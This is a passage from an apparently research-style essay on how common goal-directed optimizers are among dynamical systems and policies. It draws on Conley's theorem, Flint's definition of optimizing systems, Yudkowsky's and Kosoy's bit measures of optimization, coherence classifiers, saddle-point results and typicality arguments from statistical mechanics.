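| What the system must do | Share of random two-dimensional linear systems |
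|---|---|
| Follow steepest descent on some loss | 0 |
| Move closer to the target at every moment | about 0.146 |
| Reach the target in the long run | 0.25 |
| Lower some quadratic function at every moment | 1 |

As the dimension grows, monotonic progress becomes rare very quickly. Dean and Majumdar (2006), in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, calculated the chance that all the eigenvalues of a large random symmetric matrix have the same given sign. They treated the eigenvalues as electric charges on a line, which repel one another while a spring pulls each towards the centre. Forcing all $n$ charges to one side takes an energy that grows as $n^2$, and the probability falls roughly as

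$$e^{-0.275\,n^2}$$

where the constant is $(\ln 3)/4$. Simulations with matrices of up to about 30 rows gave nearly the same constant. The motive was string theory, where physicists wanted to know how many of the level points in a random energy landscape are true minima. Wang and Zeng (2026), in *Lower tail large deviations of the extreme eigenvalue of beta-ensembles*, have since given a rigorous treatment of such probabilities. They define the matrices as the rescaled symmetric part of a Gaussian matrix, which is just what monotonic progress depends on.

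The formula gives only the leading behaviour, so at $n = 2$ it yields 0.33 instead of the correct 0.146. At $n = 10$ it yields about one in a trillion, and at $n = 100$ something like $10^{-1200}$. These tiny probabilities support the worry in the blog post, but not its reasoning about the number of constraints. A standard test for negative eigenvalues has only $n$ conditions, one for each size of square in the top left corner of the matrix. The conditions get harder to satisfy as the squares grow, so their number is a poor guide to how rare the property is.

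But the answer also depends heavily on where the random draw is centred. Suppose every coordinate has some friction, so that $x' = -cx + Ax$. The largest eigenvalue of the random part $S$ is usually close to $\sqrt{2n}$, which is about 14 in a hundred dimensions. With $c = 15$, nearly all of these systems make monotonic progress towards the target, and with $c = 0$ practically none do. Both are natural collections of random systems, and "generic dynamical system" could refer to either.

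### Conley's theorem

So far the loss has had a simple form. If it can be any continuous function, then nearly all of the motion in a typical system can count as descent. The reason is a theorem Charles Conley published in 1978, which mathematicians often call the fundamental theorem of dynamical systems.

The theorem separates a system's chain recurrent states from its other states. A state is chain recurrent if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the system can return to it with the help of finitely many jumps, each shorter than $\varepsilon$, between stretches of its own motion. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) compares this to an adversary who manipulates a computer's round-off errors to convince us that we are on a cycle. States at rest and states on true cycles are chain recurrent, and so are some states that never quite return on their own. *Recurrent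 sets and Lyapunov functions* (Bernardi, Sensi and Wiseman, 2026) begins with the system $x' = \sin x$ on the interval from 0 to $\pi$, where only the two endpoints are chain recurrent. Every other state moves away from 0 and towards $\pi$, and $\cos x$ steadily decreases as it does.

Conley proved that every continuous system on a compact space has a continuous Lyapunov function that strictly falls whenever the system is outside its chain recurrent set. The proof builds this function from the system's attractors. An attractor $A$ is a closed set that draws in everything near it, and its dual repeller $A^*$ consists of the states that never approach it. Conley starts with

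$$\ell(x) = \frac{d(x,A)}{d(x,A) + d(x,A^*)}$$

where $d$ is distance. This is 0 on the attractor and 1 on the repeller, but it might rise for a while along the way. So the next step replaces the value at each state with the highest value that the system will meet from then on, which cannot rise. A weighted average over the future then makes the fall strict. A system has at most countably many attractors $A_1, A_2, \ldots$, and if $h_n$ is the function for the $n$th, then the sum of $h_n/3^n$ is the Lyapunov function. It fails to fall only at states that lie in $A_n$ or $A_n^*$ for every $n$, and these turn out to be exactly the chain recurrent ones.

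How much this covers depends on the size of the chain recurrent set. In *Chain Recurrent Sets of Generic Mappings on Compact Spaces*, Krupski, Omiljanowski and Ungeheuer (2018) study continuous maps from a polyhedron to itself. These maps need not be reversible, but Conley's theorem extends to them. For a residual set of these maps, the chain recurrent set is a Cantor set of measure zero. A topologically typical map therefore decreases a fixed function from almost every state. If that is enough to make a system an "optimizer of some loss", then almost all dynamical systems are optimizers almost everywhere.

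Part of the proof shows how easily a tiny change creates descent. Under the map that leaves every point where it is, every state is chain recurrent. If the polyhedron is cut into very small pieces, the map can be changed to flatten a neighbourhood of each corner onto the corner, a neighbourhood of the edges onto the edges, and so on. No point moves further than the size of a piece, yet the system now descends nearly everywhere. Further small changes don't undo this, because a map that sends a closed region strictly inside itself still does so after a slight adjustment.

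This topological result gives no probabilities, but a finite version does. If a deterministic rule on $K$ states is drawn uniformly from all such rules, the average number of states on cycles is about $\sqrt{\pi K/2}$, or roughly 1,250 out of a million. A system that starts in any other state eventually enters a cycle and never returns to its starting state. Until it enters the cycle, the number of steps remaining falls by one with each step.

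Systems that preserve volume behave in the opposite way. *Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions* (Franks, 2017) shows that if a map preserves a finite measure that gives every open set positive volume, then every state is chain recurrent. Each image of a small region has the same volume as the region, and the total volume is finite, so some image must overlap the original region. That overlap brings the system back to within a small jump of where it started. A continuous function also cannot fall in one place without rising in another, because moving every state forward one step leaves the function's average over the space unchanged.

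Frictionless mechanical systems preserve volume in the space of positions and velocities. Volume-preserving maps are meagre among all continuous maps of a polyhedron, yet a physicist who studies planetary orbits works almost entirely with volume-preserving systems. Descent is therefore typical if "all dynamical systems" means all continuous maps, but it never occurs if the phrase means frictionless mechanics.

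### Systems with a robust target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system without referring to losses. It is a system that tends to move from any state in a large set, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller target set, even if it is perturbed along the way. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it is running, it still reaches the right answer. Most programs would crash or print something wrong if treated this way. Builders working on a house are also an optimizing system, because they will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight.

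Flint notes that this is very close to the idea of an attractor. If a system maps a closed region into that region's interior, so does every system close enough to it. The set of systems with a robust target therefore contains a nonempty open set, so it is neither meagre nor shy. It also has positive measure under any measure that gives every nonempty open set positive measure.

The definition excludes some things that cruder definitions include. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that a bottle cap keeps water molecules in a small set of arrangements and might therefore count as an optimizer. Flint replies that the target set is no smaller than the set the molecules start in, and that a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back. But a ball in a valley qualifies, and so does a tree, which grows back towards its full size after losing a branch.

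It is harder to say what the definition should exclude. Flint argues that billiard balls moving around a table are not an optimizing system, because nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest. The nudge does change their final positions, but from almost any start, with almost any nudges, their velocities all go to zero. "Every ball at rest" is therefore a small target set with a large basin, and it satisfies the definition as well as the bottom of the valley does. Friction is enough to produce a robust target, and most things people handle have friction. Flint also believes that physical systems in general lack such targets, but the other example, a satellite that stays in its new orbit after a push, is nearly frictionless.

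Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree, and the degrees are more informative than the yes-or-no definition. If a robot is programmed to get the ball to the bottom of the valley, the system can cope with more kinds of disturbance, such as a barrier across the slope. The system also becomes retargetable, because flipping one sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the top instead. No microscopic change to a plain valley would have a similar effect. Worries about misaligned AI concern systems like the robot, which could pursue a different goal just as competently. Flint's broad class includes these systems along with the trees and valleys, so the size of the class doesn't show how common they are.

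### What a loose definition costs

Loosening the definition makes optimizers common, but it also makes the word less informative. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described the extreme case in 2018. Any deterministic policy maximizes some utility function over whole histories, meaning complete records of everything that happens. The function assigns 1 to each history in which the agent always acts as the policy prescribes, and 0 to all others. Even a robot that only twitches therefore counts as a perfect optimizer. The loss $\int (u+kx)^2\,dt$ makes any gain $k$ optimal in the same way, because it is zero when the controller follows $u=-kx$.

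Language models provide an even simpler example. In Farid's description of text generation, each new token lengthens the context, so the negative of the context's length falls at every step. Every language model therefore optimizes something in the loosest sense, whatever text it produces. Shah's point counts against inferring danger merely because some utility function fits an AI's behaviour. For the same reason, the rarity of optimizers is not reassuring unless the definition of an optimizer rules out something people fear.

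To predict anything, an observer has to fix the loss before seeing the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The reactor shows what that adds. Suppose the reaction becomes more violent and the error now obeys $x' = ax + u$ with $a = 2$ instead of 1. For the original loss, $3x^2 + u^2$, the best gain is

$$k = a + \sqrt{a^2 + 3}$$

which rises from 3 to about 4.65. A controller that stays at 3 still brings the error to zero, but its loss is 29% above the best possible, and at $a = 3$ it no longer removes the error at all. While $a$ was 1, this controller was an exact optimizer, and nothing in its behaviour distinguished it from one that works out its gain from the loss. Only the second controller is goal-directed in the sense that matters here, because the loss also predicts what it will do under new conditions.

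## Rarity as a measure of optimization

The controller with a gain of 3 was an exact optimizer because an engineer had picked one value out of a range of worse ones. Several researchers have built measures of optimization on this idea. They score an outcome or a system by how few of the alternatives would have done at least as well, so strong optimizers are rare by definition.

### Optimization power in bits

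The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a ranking of possible outcomes by preference and a measure $\mu$ on the space $\Omega$ of outcomes. In symbols, the optimization power behind an outcome $x$ is

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\mu(\{y : y \succeq x\})}{\mu(\Omega)}$$

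where $y \succeq x$ means that $y$ ranks at least as high as $x$. If one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one achieved, the formula gives 10 bits. A one-in-a-million result has 19.9 bits, in an example that the LessWrong post *How to measure optimisation power* quotes. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are as good. The stakes make no difference: Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world survives, and forcing it into the right position takes one bit.

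The outcomes with at least $b$ bits, which are those at the top of the ranking, make up at most $2^{-b}$ of the space. This is true for every ranking and every measure, so we learn nothing about the world from it. Similarly, only 1% of runners can be in the fastest 1%, however well or badly people run.

The formula applies to systems as well as outcomes. The number of bits of selection a property requires is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of possible systems that have it. If a reactor's gain is drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, coming within 1% of the best loss takes 3.8 bits, and doing so in ten reactors at once takes 38 bits.

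### Counting policies and preferences

In a finite problem, we can find the number of bits by counting policies. Suppose an agent can be in ten states and has four possible actions in each. A deterministic policy picks one action per state, so there are $4^{10}$ policies, or 1,048,576. If exactly one is optimal, being optimal takes 20 bits.

A more forgiving criterion requires fewer bits. Finding one of the 31 policies that differ from the optimal one in at most one state takes about 15 bits, and finding one of the 436 that differ in at most two states takes about 11. Each additional state with four actions, one of them optimal, adds two bits, so a thousand states require 2,000 bits. As states are added, the fraction of policies that are optimal falls exponentially, while the number of bits grows only in proportion to the number of states.

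Coherence also has a simple count. Suppose someone chooses between every pair of $n$ options. The choices are transitive if choosing A over B and B over C always goes with choosing A over C. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs with two possible answers each, and every transitive pattern of answers corresponds to one ranking of the options. There are $n!$ rankings, so if a coin flip decides each pair, the choices are transitive with probability

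$$\frac{n!}{2^{n(n-1)/2}}$$

| Options | Pairs | Chance that random choices are transitive | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.117 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 45 | about one in ten million | 23.2 |
| 20 | 190 | about $1.5 \times 10^{-39}$ | 128.9 |

Consistent choices among three options are very little evidence of optimization, because random choices would often be consistent too. Among twenty options, random choices would almost never be consistent. But a program that always picks the alphabetically first option is consistent with any number of options. Measured by rarity, its choices among twenty options are highly optimized, even though the program isn't pursuing anything those options would bring about.

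### Tests that random choosers would pass

Economists have a similar problem when they test whether shoppers behave as if they maximize a utility function. A shopper may pass because their choices are consistent, or because the test is so easy that anyone would pass. *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) proposed comparing real shoppers with simulated ones who pick at random from the combinations of goods that use up their budget. The power of the test is the share of these random shoppers who fail it.

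A small example shows how low the power can be. A shopper has $3 to spend each day on apples and bread, in any fractional amounts. On Monday apples cost $2 and bread costs $1, and on Tuesday the prices are reversed. The choices are inconsistent if Monday's basket would have cost less than $3 on Tuesday and Tuesday's would have cost less than $3 on Monday, because each day the shopper passed up the other day's basket even though it was cheaper. This happens only if the shopper buys more than one apple on Monday and more than one loaf on Tuesday. Each of those ranges covers a third of the combinations available that day, so a shopper who chooses at random is inconsistent one time in nine.

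Passing this test is worth only 0.17 bits. If only the budget had changed and prices had stayed the same, no pair of choices could have failed, so passing would have been worth zero bits. But weak tests add up, and a random shopper would pass forty independent tests like the first less than 1% of the time. Researchers who test language models for consistency likewise need to know how often random answers would pass before they can interpret a pass.

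### Kosoy's penalty for contrived goals

Yudkowsky's formula requires a ranking of outcomes, and picking the ranking afterwards creates the same problem as picking the loss afterwards. Suppose 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence of heads and tails. If a mind wanted exactly that sequence, then by the formula it exerted 30 bits of optimization power. Someone who picks the ranking after seeing the flips can therefore get 30 bits for any sequence by ranking it above all the others.

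Yudkowsky answers that the length of the goal's description also counts. Attributing goals to a system is worthwhile only if describing the goals, plus whatever they leave unexplained, takes fewer bits than describing the events without them. An arbitrary sequence of 30 flips takes 30 bits to specify, so supposing that a mind wanted that sequence explains nothing. "All heads" takes far fewer bits, but even then it may be simpler to say that the coin always lands heads than that it wants to.

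Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has turned both ideas into formal definitions. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, define the intelligence of a program $G$ relative to a fixed loss and a fixed set of beliefs about the world. If $G^*$ is the policy that the program carries out and $L$ is the loss expected under those beliefs, then, in simplified notation,

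$$g(G) = -\log \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\left[L(\pi) \le L(G^*)\right]$$

This is Yudkowsky's measure applied to policies instead of outcomes. It compares a policy with random policies drawn from the baseline distribution $\xi$. Kosoy and Appel suggest a baseline that favours simple policies.

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, drops the requirement that the observer know the goal. One of the variants there is

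$$g'(\pi) = \sup_{U,M}\left(\log \frac{1}{\Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\left[V_{U,M}(\pi') \ge V_{U,M}(\pi)\right]} - K(U,M)\right)$$

Here $V_{U,M}(\pi)$ is the expected utility of policy $\pi$ under the utility function $U$ and the beliefs that $M$ encodes. $K(U,M)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies both. For every possible goal and set of beliefs, the observer counts the bits the policy achieves under that interpretation, subtracts the bits needed to state the interpretation, and keeps the highest result. Kosoy slightly prefers a version that replaces the first term with the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as $\pi$.

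The penalty stops Shah's twitching robot from counting as a perfect optimizer. A utility function that rewards acting exactly as $\pi$ does has to contain a description of $\pi$, so it takes about as many bits to state as the policy itself. The penalty for those bits cancels the credit, and the robot scores about zero on that interpretation. It can't score much higher on any other, because a policy's score cannot greatly exceed the length of the shortest program for it, and the program for twitching is very short.

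High scores must be rare under this definition too. To get a final score of at least $b$ under a given interpretation, a policy must earn at least $b + K(U,M)$ bits, and a policy drawn from $\xi$ does so with probability at most $2^{-(b+K(U,M))}$. Summed over all interpretations, these probabilities total at most $2^{-b}$, because the sum of $2^{-K(U,M)}$ cannot exceed 1 if no program is the beginning of another. A random draw therefore has less than a one in a thousand chance of scoring 10 bits or more.

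Kosoy conjectures something similar for the preferred version. If a computer program generates policies using random coin flips, their average score should be at most about the program's length, so chance would add almost nothing to goal-directedness. For a trained neural network, the program would have to include the training data, so the limit could be very high.

### Policies that are optimal for random rewards

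Nobody can compute Kosoy's measures exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given job. In *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024) tried a simpler comparison in small Markov decision processes, where an agent moves between states by choosing actions and earns a reward for each move.

They sampled policies in two ways. Uniform policy sampling picks a random action for each state. Uniform reward sampling gives each possible move a random reward between −1 and 1, and then picks one of the policies that are optimal for those rewards. The score of a policy $\pi_0$ is the ratio

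$$C(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{reward sampling})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{policy sampling})}$$

Xu, Ngo and Soto call this ratio the policy's coherence and acknowledge that others use the word differently. Its average over all policies is exactly 1, so at most one policy in a thousand can score 1,000 or more. This is another measure on which high scores are rare whatever the problem is.

The ratio is hard to estimate directly because any given policy is optimal for very few reward functions. The estimate therefore comes from a classifier trained to guess which method produced a policy. If each method supplies half of the policies and the classifier gives a probability $p$ that a policy came from reward sampling, the estimated ratio is $p/(1-p)$. For example, a probability of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9.

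The main experiment used 10,000 generated problems, each with ten states and four actions. Every state had an action that left the agent where it was. A random number of moves had random rewards, and the rest had a reward of zero. The policies were optimal for half of the problems and random for the other half. The classifier was not given the rewards.

The most informative feature was how often a policy stayed put, followed by how many onward moves were available from the states it visited and how long it took to settle into a loop. Optimal policies stayed put less and kept more moves available. This makes sense because a random policy stops wherever it picks the staying action, while an optimal policy stops only if it can't do better by moving on. Combining features added only 0.01 to 0.04 to the classifier's accuracy, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression.

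The effect depended on the structure of the problems. Xu, Ngo and Soto drew 10,000 reward functions for problems in which each action led to a random mix of next states, and found that the optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all policies. The most common one turned up between one and three times. If these problems also had ten states and four actions, this is about what chance would produce, since 10,000 uniform draws from $4^{10}$ policies should include about 48 matching pairs, and should include the same policy three times in roughly one run out of seven. In such an environment, nearly every policy is about equally likely to be optimal for a random reward, so the score contains almost no information.

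Concentrating the reward has the opposite effect. If a single move earns a positive reward and everything else earns zero, an optimal policy must take a shortest route to that move from every state. Most policies don't do this for any move, so they score zero. Whether the score distinguishes goal-directed policies from others therefore depends on the distribution of goals as well as on the environment.

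Two follow-ups applied the method to larger systems. *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* used a standard game in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. The researchers trained 50 policies on random rewards for final states only and 50 on random rewards for every move, then built classifiers to distinguish the two groups. The classifiers rated new policies as the researchers expected. For example, scrambling 70 to 80 of a good policy's actions lowered its coherence rating. But the ratings of agents trained on the game's ordinary reward began to fall after about 10,000 rounds of training. The researchers took this as a sign that the classifier did not generalize to agents trained for much longer than its examples.

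Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried an analogue on Llama-2-7B, a small open language model. They fine-tuned some copies with a loss on every token of the answers to maths problems, and others with a loss on one random token per answer. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could still separate the two kinds after fine-tuning on a different set of problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens in between. The classifier had therefore detected something about how the models were trained. This is far from measuring whether a model pursues goals, because a loss on one random token is sparser than a loss on every token but no more like a goal.

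### Rarity as evidence of selection

The bits partly quantify the effort premise by measuring how much selection a property needs, relative to some distribution of unselected systems. They also matter for explaining a system that has the property, because, as Yudkowsky points out, a highly optimized event is strong evidence for an optimization process that produced it.

Suppose someone finds a list of actions for the ten-state problem and thinks there is one chance in a thousand that somebody worked it out rather than filling it in at random. They then discover that the list is the unique optimal policy. Someone solving the problem would have produced this list, while a random process would produce it once in 1,048,576 tries. The odds that somebody solved the problem go from 999 to 1 against to about 1,050 to 1 in favour.

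If an AI behaves like a coherent optimizer across a wide range of tests, the rarity of such systems is a reason to be confident that something selected for this behaviour. The rarer such systems are claimed to be, the stronger this inference is.

However, an object can be the product of optimization without optimizing anything itself. Yudkowsky counts a Toyota Corolla as an optimized object, but a Corolla has no goals. The reactor controller whose gain stays at 3 is similar, since the engineer did all the optimizing. The chess computer Deep Blue, by contrast, was designed by programmers but had to find good moves itself in every game.

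A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the formula uses the probability of doing at least this well by chance, much as a p-value does, when the evidence for an optimizer depends on how probable the observed result is with and without one. If any optimizer present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that there was none, even though chance produces something that good only once in 1,024 tries. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes an earlier method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues that makes the full comparison by calculating the probability that a system is an agent with some goal and not "just a device". Xu and Rivera note that this method had only been tried in small grid worlds.

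Other readers complained that the formula leaves out the number of trials. Blind guessing takes about a million tries on average to find the optimal policy for ten states. A search that can check the action in each state separately needs at most forty. Both searches achieve 20 bits. The bits of selection therefore don't measure how hard a property is to produce, because that also depends on the feedback the search receives.

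### The choice of prior

The number of bits also depends on the base measure, the distribution from which alternatives are drawn before any selection. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that it isn't clear what "a million random tries" means, and different interpretations can change the number of bits enormously.

One natural baseline is what would have happened without the system. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* assumes a default distribution that can represent either inaction or some default action. For example, a thermostat that keeps a room within half a degree of 20°C achieves 4.3 bits of optimization if the temperature would otherwise have been equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 30°C. In a mild week, when that range would have been 19 to 21°C, it achieves one bit.

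The choice of distribution matters even more for policies. Imagine a problem with a million states and four actions, where the only optimal policy is to take the first action everywhere. A uniform draw picks each state's action independently, so reaching the optimal policy takes two million bits of optimization. If we instead draw programs at random and favour short ones, as Kosoy does, "always take the first action" might take only a few dozen bits. Both figures are correct for their distributions, but training a neural network doesn't resemble either kind of random draw very closely.

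Favouring simplicity doesn't remove the choice, because simplicity depends on the programming language. A measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter has a similar problem. It averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, giving more weight to simple ones, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2008) showed that it is biased unless the reference machine that defines simplicity is restricted. Kosoy's preferred measure is less sensitive, since changing the machine shifts scores by no more than a fixed amount. But that amount could be large enough to outweigh the differences between systems with modest scores.

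The reactor is an extreme case of the same dependence. Hitting a gain of exactly 3 takes infinitely many bits of optimization under a uniform distribution over gains, but only a few under one that favors numbers that are short to write down.

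## When rarity supports a prediction

According to the effort premise, we should not expect a system to have a very rare property unless someone works to give it that property. A pendulum with some friction is a counterexample. Very few of its possible combinations of angle and speed are close to hanging straight down at rest, but we should expect to find it in that state an hour after the last push, without anyone's effort.

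Rarity supports a prediction only if the process that produces the system samples the possibilities roughly as the base measure does. Friction violates this condition because it gathers a wide range of starting states into a small region.

### A bound on the probability of rare sets

Let $\mu$ be the base measure, scaled so that the whole space has measure 1. Let $P$ be the outcome distribution, the probability distribution over the systems that the process in fact produces. Suppose $P$ has a density $p$ relative to $\mu$. Roughly, $p(s)$ is how many times more likely the process is to produce a system near $s$ than a random draw from $\mu$ would be. If the density never exceeds $M$, then for every set $A$

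$$P(A) = \int_A p \, d\mu \le M\,\mu(A)$$

With $M = 1{,}000$, a one-in-a-billion property has at most a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. A property that takes $b$ bits of selection has a probability of at most $M/2^b$, so $M$ must exceed $2^{b-1}$ for a process to make the property more likely than not.

Without a bound on $M$, a set of small but positive measure can have probability close to one. For any such set, of measure $\delta$, a distribution can spread 99% of its probability evenly over the set, with a density there of $0.99/\delta$. Sets of measure zero have probability zero under every distribution with a density, bounded or not. But some processes have no density. For example, an engineer who works out the best gain for the reactor and types in 3 gets an exact optimizer every time.

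Very large values of $M$ are common when a system has many parts. Suppose an engineer knows only that the reactor's best gain is between 2.5 and 3.5. Drawing uniformly from that range instead of from 0 to 10 makes $M$ equal to 10 and raises the chance of coming within 1% of the best loss from about 7% to about 70%. For ten reactors, the same rough knowledge about each makes $M$ equal to $10^{10}$ and raises the chance that all ten come within 1% from about three in a trillion to 2.6%. With a thousand parts and a factor of only two for each, $M$ is about $10^{301}$.

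$M$ measures how concentrated a process's outcomes are, not how much effort the process takes. Typing a 3 takes little effort and friction takes none, yet both concentrate outcomes. We can rely on the effort premise only if "work" means anything that concentrates outcomes.

### Why gradient descent avoids saddle points

The inference from rarity is sound in one well-understood case. A critical point of a function is a point where its gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops there. A critical point is a strict saddle if the function curves downwards in at least one direction, as a mountain pass does. People who train models once worried that gradient descent would get stuck at saddles. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proved that gradient descent from a random start, with a small enough fixed step, converges to any given strict saddle with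 probability zero.

One of their examples is the function

$$f(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}y^4 - \tfrac{1}{2}y^2$$

which has a saddle at the origin and minima at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. A step of size $\alpha$ moves the point $(x,y)$ to

$$\big((1-\alpha)x,\;\; (1+\alpha)y - \alpha y^3\big)$$

If $y$ starts at exactly zero, it stays zero while $x$ shrinks, and the descent ends at the saddle. Any small nonzero $y$ grows by a factor of nearly $1+\alpha$ at each step, so the descent moves away from the saddle. The starting points that lead to the saddle therefore form a line, which has no area.

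The general proof works backwards from the saddle. Near the saddle, the points from which descent stays nearby lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space, so they have no volume (measure zero). Any starting point from which descent converges to the saddle must reach that surface after some number of steps. For small steps, the update is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, so the set of points that land on the surface after any given number of steps also has measure zero. A countable union of such sets has measure zero, so the set of starting points from which descent converges to the saddle does too.

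Lee and colleagues get from measure zero to probability zero by assuming that the starting point comes from a distribution with a density. A programmer who always started the example at $y = 0$ would reach the saddle every time. Programmers can satisfy the assumption by drawing the initial parameters from a normal or uniform distribution. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to saddles that are not isolated, and needs the same assumption.

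The conclusion also covers only what happens eventually. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) cautions that almost certain convergence need not be fast. In the example, with $\alpha = 0.1$, $y$ takes about 140 steps to grow from one millionth to one half. The chance of starting at least that close to zero is one in a million if the programmer draws $y$ uniformly from between −1 and 1, but one in a thousand if the interval is a thousandth as wide. The size of $M$ therefore matters for the chance of a slow escape, though not for the chance of never escaping.

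Applying the same reasoning to the end of the descent would give a false prediction. Suppose the start is uniform over the square where $x$ and $y$ are between −1 and 1. With probability 1, the descent converges to one of the two minima, even though a pair of points has measure zero, just as a line does. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each step multiplies the area of a small region around a minimum by 0.72. After 100 steps, the density at the minimum is more than a hundred trillion times its initial value, and the limiting distribution has no density. The theorem works because its proof traces the rare set back to the starting points, which are random, whereas a trained neural network is closer to an end point.

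### Why a gas spreads out

Physicists and philosophers disagree about how much rarity explains in statistical mechanics, the theory that derives the behaviour of heat and gases from the motion of molecules. If someone removes a partition that held a gas in the left half of a box, the gas spreads through the whole box and never gathers on the left again. The laws of motion permit both spreading and gathering, since reversing every molecule's velocity turns one into the other.

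Goldstein, in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, defends Ludwig Boltzmann's explanation of why gases reach equilibrium. A microstate specifies the position and momentum of every molecule, and a macrostate is a set of microstates that look alike from outside. Boltzmann's entropy is proportional to the logarithm of a macrostate's volume. Letting $N$ molecules occupy a whole box instead of only one half multiplies the volume of possible microstates by $2^N$, where $N$ might be $10^{20}$. Nearly all microstates of a given energy are therefore in equilibrium, with the gas spread evenly. Goldstein concludes that a gas outside equilibrium will soon reach it unless its dynamics or its exact starting state is "ridiculously special".

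This explanation needs a measure of volume. Goldstein requires a measure that does not change with time and that people could have agreed on before considering the phenomenon. Ordinary volume in the space of positions and momenta qualifies, because the motion of an isolated mechanical system preserves it. Goldstein uses the measure only to identify exceptions rare enough to ignore, so whether a set has measure 1/2 or 3/4 does not matter.

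The density bound supports half of this account. Because the motion preserves volume, it carries the density along unchanged, so $M$ stays constant. For a gas that starts in equilibrium, $M$ is close to 1, so the chance of finding every molecule in the left half at a given later time is about $2^{-N}$. Even if $M$ were $2^{N/10}$, the chance would be negligible. This justifies assuming that the air in a room will stay spread out. But for a gas that starts in the left half, $M$ is at least $2^N$. The states outside equilibrium include all the starting states, so their measure is at least $2^{-N}$, and multiplying it by $M$ gives a bound of at least 1, which rules out nothing. The rarity of states outside equilibrium therefore does not by itself show that the gas will leave them.

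Frigg (2010), in *Why Typicality Does Not Explain the Approach to Equilibrium*, makes this objection differently, arguing that typical states do not attract atypical ones. In an example Frigg borrows from the philosopher Jos Uffink, the states along a single trajectory have measure zero, so almost all states are off the trajectory, yet a system on it never leaves. Whether a gas reaches equilibrium depends on its dynamics. Even if equilibrium takes up nearly all the volume of the state space, most microstates in some smaller macrostate could be heading for still lower entropy. In a simple model called the Kac ring, most microstates head for higher entropy, but calculations for another model, the baker's gas, suggest that they do not.

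Frigg also questions the choice of measure. Ordinary volume is the only measure that every such mechanical system preserves, but our universe is only one system, and it may preserve others. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, discussing a simpler system, pointed out that sets of measure zero keep measure zero under any measure that has a density. Frigg replies that the exceptions in a gas may have small positive measure, and another measure could make them large, which is the problem of an unbounded $M$.

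Werndl and Frigg (2012), in *Demystifying Typicality*, try to supply the missing dynamics. A system is ergodic if it spends time in each region of its energy surface in proportion to the region's volume, and epsilon-ergodic, roughly, if this holds outside a small part of the surface. Werndl and Frigg argue that the energy functions of epsilon-ergodic gases are typical in a topological sense, and conclude that gases typically approach equilibrium and stay there. Goldstein considers ergodicity irrelevant because a gas would need something like $10^{10^{20}}$ years to explore its energy surface, but gases spread out in seconds. *Explaining Thermodynamic-Like Behaviour In Terms of Epsilon-Ergodicity* (2013) rejects his conclusion. Topological typicality also doesn't imply high probability, and in the wider class of all smooth energy functions on a compact space, the non-ergodic ones are residual.

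Typicality gives wrong answers about the past. If a gas fills only the left half of a box, most of its possible microstates lead to a spread-out gas and, because the laws of physics are reversible, most also came from one. An observer who relied on this would conclude that the gas had gathered on the left by itself, even if someone had pumped it there. Physicists avoid this mistake by assuming that the universe began with very low entropy. Goldstein cites Roger Penrose's estimate that its initial state occupied about one part in $10^{10^{123}}$ of the available phase-space volume, so rarity is a very poor guide to how the universe began.

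*The Typical Principle* (Wilhelm, 2025) defends typicality as a guide to belief. If a statement is true in nearly all physically possible worlds compatible with a person's total evidence, and that evidence supports its being true in nearly all of them, then the person should believe it. Because the principle considers total evidence, someone who knows that a colleague has carefully prepared a gas so that it won't spread out should not expect it to spread. Wilhelm also requires that typicality be defined by a measure that the laws of physics invoke, because it is easy to contrive a measure on which electrons are typically positively charged. These restrictions make the principle plausible, but they also mean that it can't replace knowledge of the dynamics, since a person needs evidence that gases of a certain kind typically expand before using the principle to predict that one of them will.

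### The principle of indifference

According to the principle of indifference, someone with no reason to favour any possibility over the others should give them all the same probability. When nobody knows how a process samples, this means assuming that it samples uniformly. If accepted, the principle would supply the missing step in every genericity argument without any evidence about the process.

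The standard objection is a paradox that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. Draw a chord of a circle at random. What is the probability that it is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? There are at least three reasonable answers:

- If the two endpoints are uniform on the circle, the answer is 1/3. With one endpoint at a corner of the triangle, the other must fall on the opposite third of the circle.
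- If the distance from the centre is uniform, the answer is 1/2, because the chord must pass within half a radius of the centre.
- If the midpoint is uniform over the disc, the answer is 1/4, because the midpoint must lie in a smaller disc with half the radius.

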